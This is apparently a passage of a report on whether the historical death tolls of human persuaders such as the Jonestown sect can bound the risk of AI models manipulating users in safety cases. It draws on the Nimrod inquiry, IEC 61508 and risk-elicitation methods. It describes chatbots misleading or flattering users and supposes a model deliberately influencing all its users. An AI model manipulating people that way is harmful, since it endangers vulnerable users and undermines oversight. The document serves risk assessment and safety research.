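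A hosted chatbot also leaves a record of what it said. Nobody outside Paul Mackenzie's sect could read a transcript of what he told his followers in the Shakahola forest. Sharma and colleagues, however, could search a week of chatbot conversations without reading each one, and their first filter kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe problems. But such a record helps only if the developer checks it in time and acts on what it finds. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy of 15 who died by suicide, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

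User complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring, because people don't usually complain when an AI tells them something false such as that they are prophets. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion.

Finally, the developer can shut a model down, which no government could do to a prophecy. Removing a flaw after a week instead of a year cuts the exposure by a factor of 52, but the developer has to notice the flaw first. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that Wan had used, from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after she died. Shutting down a model can't undo what it has already persuaded people to believe, and a developer can't recall weights it has released.

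### A worked adjustment

The earlier tail estimates simply assumed that a model would cause 0.1 persuasion-driven events in the deployment window. An analyst can instead build that number from the human record. Write λ for its yearly rate under the narrow rule, which is three events in 45 years. The expected number of events of at least h* deaths that a model causes in a year is then:

λ × R′ × p′ × a′ × u × (h*/(k × x_min))^(−α)

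Here R′, p′ and a′ are the first three factors of the formula for expected harm, each divided by its value for human persuaders. k is how many times larger the model's events are, and u is the share of events that monitoring and shutdown fail to stop. The minimum size x_min is 50 deaths and h* is 2,000.

All the inputs except λ and the number of users are assumptions:

- **People reached (R′).** The world's population averaged about 6 billion over those 45 years. If human persuaders reached everyone, 1.2 billion users are 0.2 times their audience. If only one person in ten ever met somebody who might have led them into a destructive group, the ratio is 2.
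- **Share persuaded (p′).** The low value assumes that the model is as persuasive as people are. The high value assumes that its threefold lead in the donation experiment holds here too.
- **Share who act (a′).** The low value assumes that a chatbot's converts are 100 times less likely to act than a human leader's, because they have no community around them. The high value assumes no difference.
- **Size of events (k).** The high value of 10 is near the lower end of what the bank exponents imply.
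- **Tail exponent (α).** The values are the ends of the interval for a list of 25 events with an estimate of 1.
- **Share not stopped (u).** The low value assumes that the developer finds and stops nine events in ten.

| Input | Low case | High case | Rise in the result if only this input changes from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached, R′ | 0.2 | 2 | 10 times |
| Share persuaded, p′ | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
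| Share who act, a′ | 0.01 | 1 | 100 times |
| Size of events, k | 1 | 10 | 25 times |
| Tail exponent, α | 1.4 | 0.6 | 19 times |
| Share not stopped, u | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
| **Expected catastrophes per year** | **0.00000008** | **0.17** | |

In the low case, the chance of a catastrophe is about one in 13 million per year, far below the 0.1% tolerance in Clymer and colleagues' example. In the high case, it is about 16%. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case sets a stricter limit of 10⁻⁷ per year for an event with 1,000 deaths, and even the low case gives a chance twice as high.

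The share who act, a′, contributes most to the spread because its plausible values differ by a factor of 100. The number of users contributes little, since another year of growth like the last one would raise the result by only half. This ranking depends on the assumed ranges. For an analyst confident that chatbot converts are at most ten times less likely to act, the size of events would matter most.

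The high case may still be too low for an inability argument, which has to assume that the model tries. People with Jones's ambitions are rare, and a model that tried to influence all its users at once would put sustained pressure on far more people than such people ever have.

Better evidence on a′ will be hard to get. Experiments go no further than small donations and petitions, and researchers usually can't observe users acting on a chatbot's advice. With users' consent, a developer could follow up on conversations that its filters had flagged and ask the users what they did next. Even if this determined a′ exactly, the high and low results would still differ by a factor of about 23,000.

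## Whether an assessor should accept the bound as evidence

Estimates based on the human record put a model's chance of causing a catastrophe in a year anywhere from one in 13 million to 16%, depending on the assumptions. A developer is more likely to submit an estimate near the lower figure, and an assessor then has to decide how strong it is as evidence. Assessors in older industries have rules for judging such evidence, and a British aircraft accident shows how a long record of safe operation can mislead people who don't apply them.

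### What assessors ask of evidence

In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (2022) tells its inspectors to expect a safety case that is accurate, objective and "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". Every claim needs evidence and an argument that connects the two. The evidence must be stronger when the possible harm is greater, and an important claim usually needs several kinds, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. The historical record of harm from human persuasion can therefore support a safety claim about AI influence, but it will rarely be enough alone.

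Inspectors also look at how the company treats uncertainty. Cautious assumptions should make up for gaps in knowledge, but the regulator warns that undue pessimism also misleads decision-makers. The company should make weaknesses easy to find, for instance by stating them in the summary.

An assessor should also look for defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undermine a claim or its evidence. For example, a user who works in a pathogen laboratory is a defeater for any ceiling based on followers with ordinary means. The developer can answer it by denying such people access to the model or by making a weaker claim. The ceiling fails if any defeater is left unanswered, even if the death tolls behind it are accurate.

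### Thirty years of flying

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The aircraft's manufacturers had finished its safety case the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that it had been fatally undermined by a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

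The Nimrod's 30-year record was less reassuring than assumed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes the errors. The safety case cited "in-service data" for its claim that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, but couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006. If the claimed rate applied to each aircraft, a leak a fortnight would require nearly 3,000 Nimrods in the air day and night, and the whole fleet was a few dozen.

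Before the 2006 fire, crews had also seen fuel escape from a valve during air-to-air refuelling and run back into the fuselage, which Haddon-Cave thought was the most likely cause of the fire. Another Nimrod had come down in the sea after a fire its crew could not put out. The safety case treated the absence of this particular accident as evidence of safety and took no account of the events that pointed towards it.

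An assessor should likewise ask a developer for near misses in the human record, such as the rehearsals at Jonestown, as well as disasters.

The Nimrod's use had changed too. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the ageing aircraft flew much more from the late 1990s, while the government kept postponing its retirement. Safe flights in the 1980s were therefore weak evidence that it would be safe in 2006. AI products change faster, since a company may replace a model within months.

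Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* concludes from the review that an analyst who looked only at past incidents could have called the space shuttle Challenger safe the day before it broke up in 1986, or the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before it exploded in 1988.

The Nimrod is an imperfect precedent. Its defenders relied on the absence of disasters, whereas a developer who argues from Jonestown is more cautious and starts with some of the worst known disasters. Both arguments then assume that because nothing worse has happened, nothing worse will.

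### When past experience does count

Engineers accept operating history as evidence under certain conditions. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It lets a manufacturer claim that a component is "proven in use".

According to Cristal Standards (2026), the standard reserves this route for mature, stable components and requires a statistically significant history in representative environments, with control over which version was in use. The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding" and says users need a formal system for gathering data. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not ...* adds that the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and that the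 manufacturer must analyse and test any difference. For existing software, a specification from the IEC (2016), which publishes the standard, covers only the lower two of the four safety levels.

How much history is enough? *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, gives a rule of thumb. If a system fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is:

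P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

The chance of seeing no failures in time T falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ, where λ is the failure rate. Three million hours without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a million hours (the discussion gives a more cautious 90%). The rule works only if somebody would have noticed any failure and future use has exactly the same statistical properties as past use.

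The record of human persuaders supports only a weak bound by itself. Under the narrow rule, which excludes persuaders and followers with an army, a state or a fortune, no known event killed 2,000 or more people in the 45 years from 1978 to 2023. Even if that record is complete, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/45, or 6.7% a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of complete records without such an event, and lowering it to the 10⁻⁷ in Buhl and colleagues' sample case would take 30 million years. A curve fitted to the same 45 years can give a lower figure, but only by assuming the shape of the tail.

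Those limits concern human persuaders, and a failure rate can change enormously when the use changes. In the same discussion, Bishop (2013) recalls his own research on software that moves to a new setting, where people may constantly use parts of the program they rarely used before. If a fault affects one input in a million in the old setting and one in a hundred in the new one, the failure rate rises 10,000-fold, even though the code is the same. Likewise, many lonely people turn to a popular chatbot at three in the morning every night, a situation a preacher seldom encounters.

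As a remedy, Bishop proposes that testers deliberately cover all parts of a program fairly, which makes the estimated failure rate much less sensitive to changes in how the program is used. For persuasion, that would mean testing a model on many kinds of user, including rare and vulnerable ones, rather than on a sample that mirrors its current customers.

| What a proven-in-use claim needs | What the human record offers |
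|---|---|
| The same component, in a known version | People, who are not an earlier version of a language model |
| The same conditions of use, or close to them | Leaders who mostly lived among their followers, whereas a chatbot talks to users separately |
| A formal system for collecting failures | Events that police, journalists and historians happened to uncover |
| Enough operating history | 45 years, when a limit of 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 |

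A model's own history would fit these conditions better, because a hosted model has a version number and the developer can keep its conversations. If a billion people use a model for a year without harm, that is strong evidence about risks that affect users independently, but weak evidence about flaws that affect everyone at once, like the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update. For those flaws, each new version is only one trial. If ten versions have been free of such a flaw, the chance that the next one has it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

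### The opening in Google's framework

Of the company frameworks, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) most clearly allows for historical evidence. The framework lets Google release a model that has reached a critical capability level for misuse, such as the one for harmful manipulation, if Google judges that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The considerations it lists are how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will deploy the model, what other public models can already do, and "the historical incidence and severity of related events".

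A developer can't use this clause to support an inability argument. Google accepts a model that falls below every level because of what the model cannot do, without considering history. The clause applies only once a model has reached a misuse level, when the inability argument has already failed and Google is relying on safeguards. It also covers only release outside the company, so it would not help with a model that manipulates Google's own staff during internal use.

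Google doesn't define "related events" or say how much weight they should get. For manipulation, they could be sects like the one at Jonestown or a civil war like the Taiping rebellion. A reviewer could also cite the record of such events as a reason to refuse release, since the clause refers to both the severity and the frequency of past events.

### The record as a ceiling and as a floor

An assessor should not accept the record of harm from human persuasion as a ceiling on deaths. Even with a list of 20 comparable events, the next one has about a 5% chance of being the worst so far, and the developer would still have to show that a model is comparable to the people behind those events. An assessor can still accept a cap on direct fraud losses based on what users own.

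The record works much better as a lower bound, because one well-documented event, such as Jonestown, is enough to prove that harm of that size is possible. Events missing from the record do not weaken this conclusion, since finding another could only raise the lower bound.

The lower bound is based on persuasion by humans, so someone still has to argue that a model could do the same. Because a lower bound can never reduce an estimate of risk, a developer has little reason to offer one. It is more likely to appear in the opposing risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

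The same events are useful as a checklist of hazards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects companies to identify hazards by "a thorough and systematic process", and a team thinking only about chatbots and their users might miss several that have occurred in the past, such as the deaths of followers' children or the riots after a fraud.

### The record as a starting point for experts

Where data are scarce, risk analysts often ask experts for numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to do this for AI:

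1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk, by combining types of actor, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage if all of them do.
3. Estimate the risk when the actors use little or no AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators, such as test scores, that show how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how much each factor would change at a given score.
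6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of harm.

The historical record belongs in step 3. Suppose that, without AI, 1,000 would-be leaders each try once a year to found a destructive group. One in 100 gathers followers, one in ten of those leaders isolates the followers, and one in 15 of those who do leads them to mass death. Multiplying these figures gives one event every 15 years, which matches the three events found under the narrow rule. All the inputs are invented, but the record limits which combinations are plausible.

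Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol for steps that need judgement. Experts investigate the question, give private estimates, discuss the differences, and then estimate again in private. An analyst combines the results. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range around it. The private first round is useful here because people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it. An organiser could collect the first estimates before showing anyone the historical death tolls.

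A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values. Suppose AI could change three of the factors, and for each one the experts' middle estimate is no change, with a 90% range from ten times lower to ten times higher. Setting all three to their high values would multiply the risk by 1,000. If the three uncertainties are independent and log-normal, the simulated increase is larger than 1,000-fold only about 0.2% of the time. The median is still no change, but the average is a 19-fold increase because a few very high results pull it up. With a baseline of one event every 15 years, that average is more than one event a year.

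This improves on reporting only a low and a high case, as in the worked adjustment for scale, because the assessor also learns how likely the extremes are. But the probabilities are only as reliable as the ranges the experts supplied.

Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover harmful manipulation, though they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, which may exclude much of what propaganda does. Step 5 would be the weakest step for persuasion, since no study connects a persuasion score with a number of deaths. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators where experts are scarce, after comparing the models' answers with people's. This is awkward for manipulation because the danger being studied is that a model misleads people.

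A much larger exercise started from experts' own judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw one another's anonymous answers, and could change their own. They rated harm up to late 2030 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

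| Level on the scale | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments take no additional measures, and 12% if they take pragmatic ones. The category includes persuasion and manipulation, but also weapons development, cyber offence and an AI's ability to copy itself, so we can't tell how much of the 21.5% comes from persuasion. They gave "false information", which covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, 12.8%. "Disinformation and influence" is closer to the subject, and 22.1% of the experts placed it among their top three concerns. They gave each of the 24 risks,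 including this one, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even with pragmatic measures.

These numbers are hard to compare with the historical record. On this scale, Jonestown and the Rwandan genocide, which killed about 800,000 people, both count as severe. Company and legal thresholds of 50 to a few thousand deaths are far below the scale's catastrophic level, so the study can't show how likely a model is to cross them. Experts could also have imagined a top-level outcome without any deaths, because that level includes outcomes such as "global democratic collapse".

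Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not how close that average is to the truth. An assessor could still use the same procedure but ask only about persuasion and use a scale that distinguishes 100 deaths from 100,000.

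### The record as a check on a calculated figure

A risk model for AI persuasion usually describes human persuasion and then adds the AI's contribution. Analysts can remove that contribution and check whether the rest of the model reproduces the past harms of human persuasion.

In the invented example with 1,000 would-be leaders, suppose an analyst had estimated that one in two isolated groups would end in mass death, instead of one in 15. The risk model would then predict about 22 events in 45 years. If events are independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than one in a million. The analyst would have to revise some part of the model, unless there is reason to think that about 20 events of this size went unnoticed.

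Three observed events are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of between 0.6 and 9 over the same period. The check can therefore catch a tenfold error but not a twofold one. It also depends less on the choice of a worst case, because it uses the number of events and not only the largest. But analysts need to search systematically for smaller events, or they will reject a correct risk model.

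Murray and colleagues mention a similar check for biological weapons, saying that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound applies only to attackers with the tools available in those years. A persuasion risk model that reproduces the human record has likewise been tested only on human persuasion. To test the AI part, analysts have to compare the model's predictions with what happens after release. If it predicts ten times as many events as before and the number does not rise, they should review the model.

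### A figure that people can check, or false assurance

A developer can reasonably defend a human-derived figure because the alternative is often an unstated guess. A company that releases a model has in effect decided that the likely harm is tolerable. If it gives no number, outsiders can't tell whether it had 100 deaths in mind or 100,000. The historical events behind a human-derived figure are public, so anybody can count the victims again or ask why the Xhosa cattle-killing is missing. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to have their workings visible on the outside, like the Pompidou Centre, and a published list of events with a stated inclusion rule comes close to that. Murray and colleagues likewise argue that numbers make it easier to locate disagreements and discover mistakes.

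But a precise figure can make people feel safer than the evidence justifies. Haddon-Cave said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into false security. The Nimrod's safety case listed fire suppression in a part of the aircraft that had none, and the Military Aviation Authority notes that this could have discouraged people from thinking harder about fire there. A ceiling of 1,000 deaths could similarly discourage a team from paying for a long persuasion trial. The developer also chooses the list of cases after learning the threshold, and can lower the ceiling by leaving out one disputed case, such as the cattle-killing.

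The objection is decisive against treating human persuasion as a ceiling on severity, because a ceiling can lead people to stop looking for worse harms. It is much weaker against a floor, which reassures nobody, or against a check that a risk model can fail. With expert estimates, the risk of false reassurance depends on how the developer presents them. An assessor can reduce that risk by having someone other than the developer choose the inclusion rule before anyone calculates a figure, and by rejecting any average given without its range.

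### What an honest claim would say

Engineers at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave consulted thought that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe". A developer who took that advice could make a claim such as this one:

A search for events between 1978 and 2023 found three that killed at least 50 people and in which neither the persuader nor the followers had an army, a state or a fortune. None of the three killed as many as 2,000 people. If the search missed no such event with at least 2,000 deaths and the rate was steady, we can be 95% confident that human persuasion without those resources causes one less than once every 15 years. The developer has not shown that this rate applies to its model. Its estimates of the model's risk range from one in 13 million to 16% a year, and it does not claim that the risk is below 0.1%.

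The 95% in this statement holds only if the statement's assumptions do. Suppose a developer applied the human limit to its model, and an assessor gave even odds that this was justified. The assessor's confidence in the limit would then be 0.5 × 95%, or 47.5%, plus any chance that the limit held for some other reason. Collecting more historical cases would tighten the limit, but only evidence about the model could improve those even odds.

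The Office for Nuclear Regulation also expects a safety case to state the period for which it is valid. For a claim about persuasion, that period should end when the developer changes the model or opens it to a new kind of user, or when somebody uncovers an event larger than those on the list.
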